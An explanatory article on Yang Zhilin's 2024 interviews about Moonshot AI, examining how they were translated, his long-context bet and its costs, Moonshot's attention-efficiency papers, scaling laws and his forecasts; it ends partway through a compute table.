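# Yang Zhilin's Long Interviews and LatePost's Reporting on Moonshot AI

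## The interviews, who conducted them, and how they reached readers abroad

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟, born 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist and a founder and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi assistant and the language models behind it. He has explained his thinking at unusual length for the head of a young company, mostly in Chinese. Most of that explanation comes from two interviews in February 2024, when Moonshot had about 80 employees and Kimi was four months old. In them he discussed why he made his technical bets and how a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) might cover its costs. Wide interest abroad came much later. *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (Combs, 2026) introduced him to readers of The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, on 17 July 2026, after the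 new model Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap with American models and US shares had fallen.

Yang uses a few technical terms throughout the interviews. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Training is the long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, until its predictions fit a very large set of examples. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download those parameters and run the model. Moonshot sometimes releases them after a delay. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *10 posts tagged “moonshot”* that the weights were not out yet and that Moonshot promised them by 4 November.

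### Yang before Moonshot

Yang comes from Shantou, in southern China. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian profile *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026), he won a first prize in the national informatics olympiad, which earned him direct admission to Tsinghua University. He began there in thermal engineering and switched to computer science in his second year. His supervisor was Tang Jie, who later founded the AI company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Yang then spent four years on a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, finishing in 2019. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who also ran AI research at Apple, and William Cohen of Google. Yang later told Tencent News that he had settled on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to rank a speech recogniser's candidate transcriptions.

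Yang is joint first author, with the researcher Zihang Dai, of two papers that were well known to specialists before Kimi became known. Transformer-XL improved the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models. Earlier versions processed text in separate segments of fixed length and lost each segment when they moved on to the next. Transformer-XL stores the internal results from one segment for use in the next, which lengthens the usable context. Yang was therefore researching longer context years before his company made it its first focus. XLNet changed the training task so that the model predicts the words of a passage in many different orders and learns to use the words on both sides of a gap. It outperformed Google's BERT, then the leading model, on 20 language tasks. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* adds that Yang contributed to Pangu and Wudao,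 two of the earliest large Chinese models.

According to Salakhutdinov, whose account the Ukrainian profile retells, an executive who reported directly to Tim Cook asked whether Yang would join Apple, and the company was ready to let him work from Beijing. Yang declined. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) records that he had already co-founded Recurrent AI in 2016, while still a doctoral student.

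### The founding story

Yang gave the fullest account of how Moonshot began in a February 2024 interview with the business journalist Zhang Xiaojun for Tencent News. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he was already looking for people to form a team. He then spent a month or two in the United States, where engineers had started using ChatGPT to write their half-yearly performance reviews and where, he said, everyone was still up at two in the morning. One night he made a quick estimate of how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the project would take, what training would cost, how many users the finished model would serve, and what it would cost to run it for them. He concluded that he would need at least $100 million within a few months. He could not tell many people about this because none of them would have thought it possible.

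Yang began raising money in earnest in February 2023, and Moonshot was founded on 1 March. He thinks February was the only month when fundraising would have worked. In December or January, China was still dealing with the pandemic and investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT. By April, he said, there would have been basically no chance. The best time to hire was March and April, when researchers who had worked on narrower kinds of AI came to believe that general AI was the only thing worth working on for the next ten years.

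Yang is the only witness to most of this story, and he told it during his third funding round, which Zhang put at more than $1 billion (the company declined to comment). His own figures for the first year are less dramatic than the story. The first round raised less than $100 million, and later money took the total past that mark. Two rounds in 2023 together raised nearly 2 billion yuan, or around $280 million. The one-month window can also only have applied to a company that had no money yet. When Zhang suggested that the market had turned cold in the middle of 2023, Yang answered that Moonshot had closed a round in the second half of that year.

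### Who asked the questions

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), the research publication of the venture-capital firm Shixiang, published the first interview on 21 February 2024. Its three interviewers, Tianyi, Penny and Shixiang's founder, Li Guangmi, talked with Yang for two hours. They ask what investors who follow the technology would ask: whether the transformer can lead to AGI at all, how much more money it would take, and how to price the result. They seldom push back, and their introduction praises Yang as a founder who truly "understands" large models. The interview is still the best source for his technical reasoning because he has room to finish an argument.

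Tencent News published its interview eight days later, on 29 February, in its series Periscope (潜望). Zhang Xiaojun, the tougher interviewer, printed a full transcript, lightly edited for readability. She confronted Yang with named critics, among them Zhu Xiaohu, an investor who backs only applications of large models, and Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner with whom Yang had once written a paper. She also quoted Li Guangmi, from the other interview, as saying that the technology of Chinese model companies was not yet very recognisable. Yang thought it was okay and said a year had only been enough to get the basic framework running. Some of his replies to her are only one line long, which makes them hard to interpret even though they are easy to quote.

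The outlet may have a conflict of interest, since ChinaTalk lists Tencent among Moonshot's investors. Tencent probably invested after Zhang's article, which names Alibaba, Lishi Capital and the social-media company Xiaohongshu as backers of the round then under way but does not mention Tencent. Zhang's questions also do not read like those of a part-owner of Moonshot.

The third text, which is less substantial, comes from a session that Yang held for several media outlets at the launch of k0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning. APPSO, an AI channel of the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), published part of the session on 19 November 2024 without saying who asked each question. Eight days earlier, the outlet Waves (暗涌) had reported that investors in Yang's previous company had brought an arbitration case against him. APPSO mentions the dispute in its opening lines, but none of the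 questions it printed are about it. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* covered the same launch in English.

Zhang interviewed Yang again in 2025 for her podcast, whose conversations run two to seven hours, according to Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. In November 2025 Moonshot took written questions from the public on Reddit. China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper, spoke to Yang during the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, probably in 2026, and BCCCI's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reprints the piece. Elon Musk had praised Moonshot's "attention residuals", a change to how a network's layers pass on their results, and Yang responded that the company was exploring further ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models.

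LatePost (晚点LatePost), a Chinese business news outlet that covers technology companies and produces the podcast LateTalk, has reported news about Moonshot but conducted none of these interviews. No full-length LatePost interview with Yang has come to light, though one may exist. The February 2024 quotations come from either Overseas Unicorn or Tencent News. The source matters because an answer to a sympathetic investor carries different weight from one given to a sceptical reporter.

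### Two English versions

Readers who don't know Chinese can use two translations. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, translated the Overseas Unicorn interview. A second translation, which circulates online, covers that interview, the Tencent interview and the APPSO session, with bracketed notes and a glossary of several dozen terms. ChinaTalk's version reads better but lacks the founding story, which the second translation includes. It isn't safe to quote numbers from either translation without checking the original.

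Chinese uses units of a hundred million (亿) for large sums, and both translations make mistakes converting them. Asked how much more AGI would cost, Yang said 百亿美元级别, on the order of ten billion dollars. ChinaTalk's "tens of billions" is close enough, but the second translation's "hundreds of billions" is ten times too high. A few lines later, the interviewers suppose that training a model in 2025 might cost 几十亿, several billion dollars, and the whole search for AGI 千亿, a hundred billion or more. The second translation gets both figures right, but ChinaTalk's are ten times too high, with "tens of billions" for the model and a "trillion-dollar gamble" for the search. ChinaTalk also expands FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but Yang meant the total number of operations. Tencent News made the same mistake in Chinese.

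The wording matters most where Yang described the kind of company he wanted to run. He told Overseas Unicorn that Moonshot hoped to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He then spoke favorably of 东方的效用主义, which literally means "Eastern utilitarianism". The second translation uses "Oriental utilitarianism", while ChinaTalk uses "the Asian mindset towards commercialization".

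The literal translation sounds like a school of moral philosophy, and "Oriental" sounds dated in English in a way that 东方 does not in Chinese. ChinaTalk's version seems closer to what Yang meant, since his next remark was that people who care nothing for commercial value will find it very hard to make a great product. But Yang's noun is about usefulness, and "mindset" turns it into a regional attitude. A week later he told Zhang more bluntly that one has to make money and have ideals too.

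Yang also uses 雕花, which means carving ornament, as on a wooden panel, for research that polishes a detail and misses the larger question. The example he gave Zhang was inventing ever stranger network designs to slightly reduce the error on a small dataset of one or two million tokens. He said the most important thing he learned as an intern at Google, where he started on transformer language models at the end of 2018, was to free himself from this habit. He added that nobody should invent a new algorithm for a problem that more computing power can solve.

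The second translation keeps the metaphor, as "detailed woodcarving", and its glossary describes it as the opposite of the Bitter Lesson. That is the title of a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computing power prove most effective in the end. ChinaTalk translates the word as "over-optimization", which is clear, but a reader of ChinaTalk alone cannot tell that the same word appears in both interviews and is something of a motto. Yang did accept some carving, telling Zhang that better reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) would need some more of it.

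In one place, the second translator seems to have added an idea that Yang expressed elsewhere. Yang said that the ceiling of an application shows in how the connection between a person and an AI grows over the years. In the translation, they connect "with a context length of many years", but the Chinese does not mention context length. The addition is a reasonable guess, given how much Yang emphasized long context windows in other places.

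The tone also changes. 刷榜, roughly "gaming the leaderboards", becomes "Goodhart that benchmark ranking", after the economists' rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. Yang's message to his competitors, 一起努力 ("let's all work hard"), becomes the Japanese "Ganbatte". His earlier company, Recurrent AI, appears in the notes as "Circular Intelligence", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so English readers who search for that name will have trouble finding the company.

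### Quotation in 2026

The Tech Buzz China profile, dated 10 June 2026, a few weeks before Kimi K3, still quotes a line from the Tencent interview, in Chinese and English, as a sample of Yang's thinking. In that line, he says AI is not about what product-market fit (PMF) he finds in the next year or two, but about how to change the world in the next ten to twenty. PMF is the point at which a product clearly meets a demand, so that people will keep using or paying for it. The profile cites the title of an exclusive interview, which differs from the headline Tencent News used.

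Yang said this in response to Zhu Xiaohu, who had said that PMF was the hardest part and that throwing money and people at it would not help. Yang agreed that PMF was important but objected to rushing it, because a better general model could wipe out a product built on today's abilities. A little later he told Zhang that having no users and no revenue at all was definitely not acceptable, although the sentence on its own suggests he had no interest in revenue.

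The profiles published after Kimi K3 open with Yang himself more than with his arguments, and several reached readers second- or third-hand. ChinaTechNews's *Yang Zhilin* (9 August 2026) appears to be a repost of a MoneyWeek article, which relies on a Telegraph article of 21 July. Acento's *Yang Zhilin, aficionado del rock que fundó la empresa china Moonshot AI* seems to be a Financial Times profile in Spanish. InternetUA quotes Tang Jie's recommendation of Yang for a scholarship and credits CNN. A line from a 2024 interview can easily lose its credit to the outlet that first printed it when it is republished this way.

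Journalists most like to write about Yang's taste in music. The headline of Caixin's *【商圈】月之暗面杨植麟* (9 September 2026), a Chinese profile, describes his path from rock youth to AI star, and ChinaTechNews calls him a prog-rock devotee. Moonshot's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon", as in the Pink Floyd album, but the newsletter article AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* quotes Yang explaining the name by comparing AGI to the side of the moon that nobody sees. When Zhang visited in February 2024, she found a white piano at the office door and no company logo. Yang told her there was also a Pink Floyd record on the piano, and that he didn't know who had put it there.

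In InternetUA's account, Yang also says he went back to China because the country had spent decades building the best system in the world for training talent. Neither February 2024 interview contains a similar statement. When Zhang asked him then whether he wanted to build the Chinese OpenAI, he answered that Moonshot did not want to make "China's" anything and that a real AGI company would have to be global.

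## Why Yang bet first on long context

Yang told Tencent News that Moonshot chose long context in February or March 2023, as soon as the company was founded. The usual plan for a Chinese lab was to catch up with GPT-3.5 that year and GPT-4 the next. Yang also wanted an ability that GPT-4 lacked. A year later, he told Overseas Unicorn that there was still no consensus on long context. Other labs were also working on it, though few people expected as much from it as Yang did. Anthropic had offered a 100,000-token window since May 2023, five months before Kimi appeared, and Google announced Gemini 1.5, with a window of up to a million tokens, six days before the Overseas Unicorn interview came out.

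### Context as memory

Yang compares a large model to a new kind of computer whose context window is its memory. Early conventional computers had very little memory, but it grew by several orders of magnitude over several decades, and he expected context windows to grow in the same way. A conventional computer can also represent anything as zeros and ones, while a language model in 2024 could take in a book but not everything on a hard drive. He argued that with a long enough window, people could feed the model raw data without a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it.

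He then described how context lengths had grown. Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns the meanings of words from their neighbors, had a context of about 5 words. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary, reached about 20. LSTMs, an improved kind of RNN, reached several dozen, transformers several thousand, and the models of early 2024 several hundred thousand. He said, in ChinaTalk's translation, "Every problem is essentially a long-context problem." He also said that with a billion tokens of context, today's problems would no longer be problems.

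These figures are rough, and they don't all measure the same thing. Word2vec's 5 is a setting that the programmer picks, the transformer's thousands are a hard limit, and the RNN's 20 is a guess at how far back the network retains information in practice. Yang's Transformer-XL paper reported that its model learned dependencies 80% longer than RNNs did and 450% longer than ordinary transformers did, which would mean that early transformers learned shorter dependencies than RNNs. Context still grew over the long run, but that doesn't show that longer context caused the progress, because parameters, data and computing power grew over the same years.

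*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a Moonshot paper Yang co-authored, offers better support. It mentions that a model's error in predicting the next token falls along a power law as the text before that token gets longer. More context therefore helps predictably, but with diminishing returns, and there is no length at which the remaining problems disappear.

Yang wanted long context only if the model could make good use of the text. A developer can make a model accept any amount of text by letting it ignore most of it, for example by having each token attend only to its recent neighbors. Yang told Zhang that the number of tokens means little by itself, and that one has to look at how well the model reasons within the window, how faithful it is to the original text and whether it follows instructions. This is what he meant by "lossless" in "lossless long context". His example was a recruiter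 who gives Kimi 50 résumés to screen. The model has to keep the details of all 50 and compare them, and forgetting one can spoil the result. Users found this application themselves; Moonshot had not known to test for it before the launch.

Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters when it launched in October 2023, and in March 2024 Moonshot began testing a version that could take in 2 million. Yang said the first version beat OpenAI's models in many specific situations because of "lossless compression". He didn't explain the technique or give test results in either interview.

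### A user's history in place of fine-tuning

Yang thought the value of an AI product ultimately lay in personalized interaction, and that the products of the time offered almost none. He said that if you give ChatGPT the same prompt today and tomorrow, the result is basically the same unless OpenAI has changed the model. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a user. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear in the long run. If a model reasons well, follows instructions and stays consistent over a long context, it doesn't need new weights for each user, because the company can put the user's whole history of conversations, preferences and corrections in front of every new request. An instruction that starts at 10 words might grow to 10,000 or a million. He pointed to OpenAI's custom GPTs, which people were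 already making by writing elaborate instructions, without any training.

This would also give the company a different measure of success. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that the long-term value of an AI product depends on how much personal information people are willing to put into it, which depends on whether they trust it. He told Zhang that a user's history with the machine cannot be replicated. If he meant that this history would keep users on Kimi, the argument seems weak, because a plain-text history is easier to take to a competitor than fine-tuned weights.

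### What a billion tokens would cost

Keeping such a history in memory has a high cost now, but Yang said it could become very low. In a transformer, each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the content they take from it. The system stores both to avoid recomputing them.

An illustrative model has 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) of dimension 128, and uses 2 bytes per number. One token takes up 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB. The first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. The same token takes about 4 bytes as plain English text.

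| Tokens in context | Stored context | Pairs of tokens to compare, relative to 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 49 GB | 1 |
| 1 million | 246 GB | 25 |
| 1 billion | 246 TB | 25 million |

Nvidia's H100, the leading GPU of 2023, had 80 GB of memory. One user with a 200,000-token context would fill more than half of it, not counting the model's parameters, and a billion tokens would take more than 3,000 such chips. The number of comparisons grows faster than the memory needed, because under full attention every token attends to every earlier one. A billion tokens is 5,000 times as many as 200,000, so it requires 5,000², or 25 million, times as many comparisons.

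### How Moonshot tried to cut the cost

Moonshot's first published answer changed how its servers handle requests and left the model as it was. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that runs Kimi. The model first processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of computation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, reading the stored context at every step, so memory becomes the limit. Mooncake runs the two stages on separate machines and keeps stored context in the servers' ordinary memory and solid-state disks. When a request begins with text the system has already processed, the system can load the stored keys and values instead of computing them again. Yang's plan for personalization needs something like this, since every request would begin with the user's history.

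In some simulated cases Mooncake handled up to 525% more traffic than the baseline, and on real workloads it let Kimi handle 75% more requests. The experiments replayed the timing and length of real requests with a dummy model, so they measure capacity, not answer quality. Qin and colleagues also released a sample of 23,608 requests from one hour of Kimi traffic. The average input was 8,590 tokens and the average answer was 182. Those inputs are long for a chatbot but a small fraction of the window Moonshot advertised. Even an unlimited cache would already have held only 55% of the context blocks when they were needed.

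MoBA, short for Mixture of Block Attention, reduces the number of comparisons. Lu and colleagues cut the context into blocks and average the keys in each block into one summary. Each token is first scored against the summaries for relevance, then attends in detail only to the highest-scoring blocks and its own. The model selects which blocks to attend to instead of following a fixed pattern, a principle Lu and colleagues call "less structure" and one that fits Yang's dislike of woodcarving.

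The main test compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with and without MoBA, both extended to a million tokens of context. In the MoBA version, each token attended to 12 blocks of 4,096 tokens, skipping about 95% of a million-token input, and the attention layers processed the input up to 6.5 times faster. In a separate run at 10 million tokens, they were 16 times faster. On RULER, a set of recall and tracing tasks, the MoBA version scored 0.7818 at 128,000 tokens, against 0.7849 for full attention.

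The speed figures make the accuracy result look more impressive than it is. At 128,000 tokens, 12 blocks still cover more than a third of the input. At a million tokens, the accuracy test was a "needle in a haystack", in which the model has to find one planted sentence, and at 10 million the experiment measured only time. The last three layers used full attention throughout, and every layer used it when the model wrote its answers. MoBA also doesn't reduce memory use, because a later token may need any of the blocks. Nine months later, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* that the method depends critically on telling relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. They got better results with smaller blocks and wrote GPU code to make small blocks fast.

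*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the memory that attention needs by using three layers of a new kind, called Kimi Delta Attention, for every ordinary attention layer. A layer of the new kind keeps a table of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. For each new token, the layer looks up what the table returns for the token's key, subtracts that from the token's value, and writes in the difference. The model controls how quickly old entries fade, separately for each channel of the table. Each head's table is 128 by 128, or 16,384 numbers, and ordinary attention with heads of the same size would use that much space after 64 tokens.

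No table of that size can hold a whole book, which is hard to reconcile with the word "lossless". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval from long contexts is the main weakness of purely linear attention, so every fourth layer of their model still keeps all the tokens. The model has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Compared with a full-attention model trained the same way, it cut stored context by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

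*Kimi Linear* tests accuracy at 128,000 tokens. The new design beat full attention by 84.3 to 81.3 on RULER and by 29.6 to 22.6 on MRCR, where a model must pick one exchange out of a long conversation full of near-copies. A score of 29.6 out of 100 is still far from lossless. Full attention stayed slightly ahead on LongBench v2 and Frames, which depend more on reasoning across documents. At least one other developer has since adopted the method after its own experiments. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same three-to-one mix and reports gains of about 2 to 6 points in mathematics over the linear attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

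The saving from that mix is a constant fraction. In the illustrative model, it would reduce the memory for a billion tokens from 246 TB to about 61 TB, but each remaining full-attention layer would still compare 25 million times as many pairs as at 200,000 tokens. Using even fewer full-attention layers can hurt quality. With 15 linear layers to each full one, the model predicted held-out text worse than full attention alone did. The methods in Moonshot's papers make a million tokens practical, but a billion would need a further method.

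### The bet in 2025 and 2026

Competitors did follow. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with million-token windows from another leading Chinese lab. At that length, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored context that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. Moonshot's own *Kimi K3* (2026) also describes a model with a million-token window, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* treat its design as largely that of Kimi Linear.

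Context length has grown much more slowly than Yang predicted. He told Overseas Unicorn that there was a kind of Moore's law for context and that growth would probably be exponential. But the 2-million-character window of March 2024 already held at least a million tokens, since a token usually covers one or two Chinese characters, and K3's window is no larger. Some developers have advertised longer windows, such as Meta with 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, but that is still only a hundredth of Yang's billion.

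Accuracy within the window has been the harder problem, as Yang warned. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark from Adobe Research and LMU Munich, tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text when the question is worded differently from the fact. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its official window. GPT-4o is old now, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports strong results at a million tokens, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests.

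*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for K3 at a million tokens consists of benchmark scores. Moonshot did not publish measurements of the mechanism, such as how much attention its layers still waste on the first token regardless of content. Users care more about scores than about these measurements, but a benchmark covers only the tasks its designers chose, and Yang's recruiter with 50 résumés was not among them.

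Fine-tuning is still routine inside the labs. DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then applies reinforcement learning and merges the specialists into one model. Moonshot also put Kimi Linear through several stages of fine-tuning. This is consistent with Yang's claim, which was about adapting a finished model to its users. Later developments support that narrower claim. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations without retraining. There is also some evidence that models can learn from context. In *Kimi Linear*, the new design scored 90.0 on a test of learning to classify texts from labelled examples in the context window, though a person's tastes are harder to learn than a set of labels.

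Retrieval, which means fetching only the relevant passages and putting those in the window, is also still in use, partly within the model itself. MoBA scores blocks and reads the best ones, much as a search engine does with documents, and DeepSeek-V4 makes a similar selection among compressed entries. Retrieval from outside the model also still needs far less memory than a long window. Fetching 10,000 useful tokens from a million-token history would take 2.5 GB in the illustrative model, instead of 246 GB for the whole history. But retrieval works badly when the answer depends on the whole collection, as with the résumés, and a long window is then worth the extra memory.

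The best reply on Yang's side is that agents need long context. Every file an agent opens and every result it gets back is added to its context, and it may need any of them many steps later. Long chains of written reasoning take up room too. Kimi Linear was designed with this kind of work in mind, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites complex agent workflows as one reason very long contexts have become critical. Yang had part of the idea in February 2024, when he told Zhang that an instruction tens of thousands of words long might define many agents. But he talked mostly about people confiding in an assistant over years, and they could manage with a much shorter window. Someone who exchanges 2,000 tokens a day would take about 500 days to fill a million-token window.

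Moonshot was slow to apply its early work to its largest models. K3's trillion-parameter predecessor still used full attention in every layer, and by the time K3 replaced it in July 2026, DeepSeek had its own million-token design.

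## Scaling, the road to AGI, and safety

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that in 70 or 80 years of work on AI, only the scaling law had worked. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data and computation. When Zhang asked him a week later how likely scaling was to fail in the end, he answered "about 0".

### The case for scaling

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and Yang thinks this is a universal way to represent things. Language is a limited projection of the world, he argues, but if the tokens also cover pictures, video and the files on a hard drive, the same training produces a general model of the world. He told Zhang that a framework is worth scaling only if it is general enough to fit every problem and improves whenever it gets more computing power. BERT, the most popular design of 2019, could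 have grown much larger and still been unable to write an article. He dismissed diffusion, the usual method for generating images, for the same reason.

He also treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a program can store that token in −log₂ p bits. If the model gives a 99% probability to 北 as the first character of the Chinese name of China's capital, storing that character takes about 0.014 bits, while a character with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. To compress well, a model has to learn the regularities in its data. Yang's example was a picture of a water glass, where the model should learn the shape and treat the color as random.

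Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the standard formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that no model can remove, like the color of Yang's glass. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the predicted error is about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). Making both ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted error to about 1.81. The formula does not predict what new abilities, if any, a model gains from that reduction.

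Yang said that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models follow a different scaling law from dense ones. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while an MoE model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens operations, so the inactive experts add capacity with little extra computation. Moonshot later reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that a model using one expert in 48 reached the same error with 1.69 times less computation than a model using one in 8. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 is sparser still, using 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. This sparsity does not reduce the extra resources that a long context requires.

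His remark about synthetic data (data that a model writes) is harder to fit into the formula. He said it lets the amount of data grow while the number of operations stays constant, but every extra token requires more computation. He probably meant that synthetic data gives a lab more distinct material for the same number of tokens processed. Moonshot ran an experiment of this kind for K2. Training ten times on the same passages gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Training once on each of ten rewordings, with about the same amount of computation, gave 28.9%.

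Yang's "about 0" is hard to judge because he uses "scaling" so broadly. He told Zhang that hallucination would also be solved through a scaling law, though something else would be scaled, and he told Overseas Unicorn that alignment (training a model to behave as people want) has its own scaling law. If scaling means adding more of anything that improves a model, the claim can hardly be wrong. It is more informative if it means that AGI needs no framework beyond next-token prediction, which Yann LeCun disputed.

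### LeCun's objection

On 18 February 2024, three days after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that modeling the world by generating pixels was wasteful and doomed to failure. Text has a finite set of symbols, so a model can give each one a probability, but the next second of a video can unfold in countless ways, most of which differ in details that don't matter, such as how leaves move in the wind. LeCun wants models to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore those details.

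Zhang read the post to Yang, who replied that a video model compresses the raw world, while a text model compresses human behavior, which has already passed through a brain. He thought a mixture of both would probably help intelligence grow. He doubted that a model could compress well if it couldn't generate, even though generating video might not be the purpose.

Zhang later raised LeCun's view that language models cannot learn true knowledge of the world and that they hallucinate more as they grow. LeCun's best-known version of this argument concerns answer length rather than model size. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers. Yang said he saw no fundamental bottleneck, only small technical problems, and agreed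 when Zhang suggested that LeCun was exaggerating.

Yang has turned out to be right about text. LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models now write tens of thousands of tokens in which they find their own errors and backtrack.

LeCun has a better case on video and physical action. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model to predict summaries of video instead of pixels and used it to plan a robot arm's movements. The model took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. The test covered only a few simple tasks, but it supports LeCun's charge that generation is wasteful, which Yang had not really answered. Compressing well may require the ability to generate, but that does not make generation efficient. Yang also conceded part of the point when he told Zhang that nobody yet knew how to put language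 and video generation into one model, and that no proven architecture existed.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

By November 2024 journalists were asking whether scaling had reached its limits. At the k0-math launch Yang said that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had room for another half to one generation of models. He expected the leading models of 2025 to use up that room, and the most important work after that to be in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and is rewarded for the good ones. He called this scaling by a different method. People cannot label every step of every solution, but he thought 100 labeled examples could have a large effect if the AI did the rest of the thinking.

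This built on what he had said in February, when he compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable and said the next generation had to unplug the data cable. He had also said that mathematics and code were the easy places to start, because generating data for them is relatively easy. He now added a date for the end of pre-training's dominance. But his company kept pre-training larger models. K3, released 20 months later, has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

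k0-math was Moonshot's first public result from the new approach. In the company's tests it beat o1-mini and o1-preview, the two reasoning models OpenAI had released, on Chinese entrance exams for high school, university and graduate school and on MATH, a set that includes introductory competition problems. On two harder sets of competition problems, OMNI-MATH and AIME, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best score. Yang showed it trying eight or nine approaches to a problem, failing with all of them, and then combining two or three into a correct solution. This is the kind of recovery that LeCun's formula leaves out. The model also overthought easy questions. Asked for 1 + 1, it suspected a trick, pictured two apples, checked the result again with hours and only then answered 2.

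Two months later Moonshot published *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which explains the method behind a stronger successor. For each problem the model writes several solutions, and a checker gives a reward r of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then maximizes

E[r] − τ · KL(new model ‖ current model)

The first term is the expected reward. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the current model's, and τ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. In practice, the update compares each solution's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two correct solutions more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each.

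Moonshot's researchers left out the usual second model that estimates how promising each intermediate step is. They reasoned that using one would penalize a wrong turn even when the main model later recovered and learned from it. They also didn't explicitly search a tree of possible steps. Instead, they allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context so that the model could plan, fail and correct itself in one long text. To make this practical, they saved very long attempts partway through and continued them in a later round. Yang's early work on long context helped here in a way he had hardly mentioned in February.

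The researchers also added a length reward during training to discourage overthinking. It favors the shorter of two correct solutions and penalizes long wrong ones.

| Test | Kimi k1.5 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| MathVista (problems with images) | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.5 | 67.2 |

The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so the difference there is about one problem. Moonshot seems to have roughly caught up with o1, a large step from k0-math. The researchers also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, although the larger model generally needed fewer tokens. That supports Yang's claim that computation used for reasoning can replace some of the computation used for a larger model, at least where a checker can verify the answer.

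### The forecasts

In February 2024, Yang made several predictions with dates attached. The easiest to check is his confident prediction that Moonshot would have a model trained with around 10²⁶ operations within a year. He said the best models at the time had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. K2 came out in July 2025, five months after the deadline, and *Kimi K2* reports its active parameters and training tokens. The table shows two hypothetical cases for K3.

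| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, with as many tokens as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, with enough tokens to meet the forecast | 104 billion | 160 trillion | 10²⁶ |

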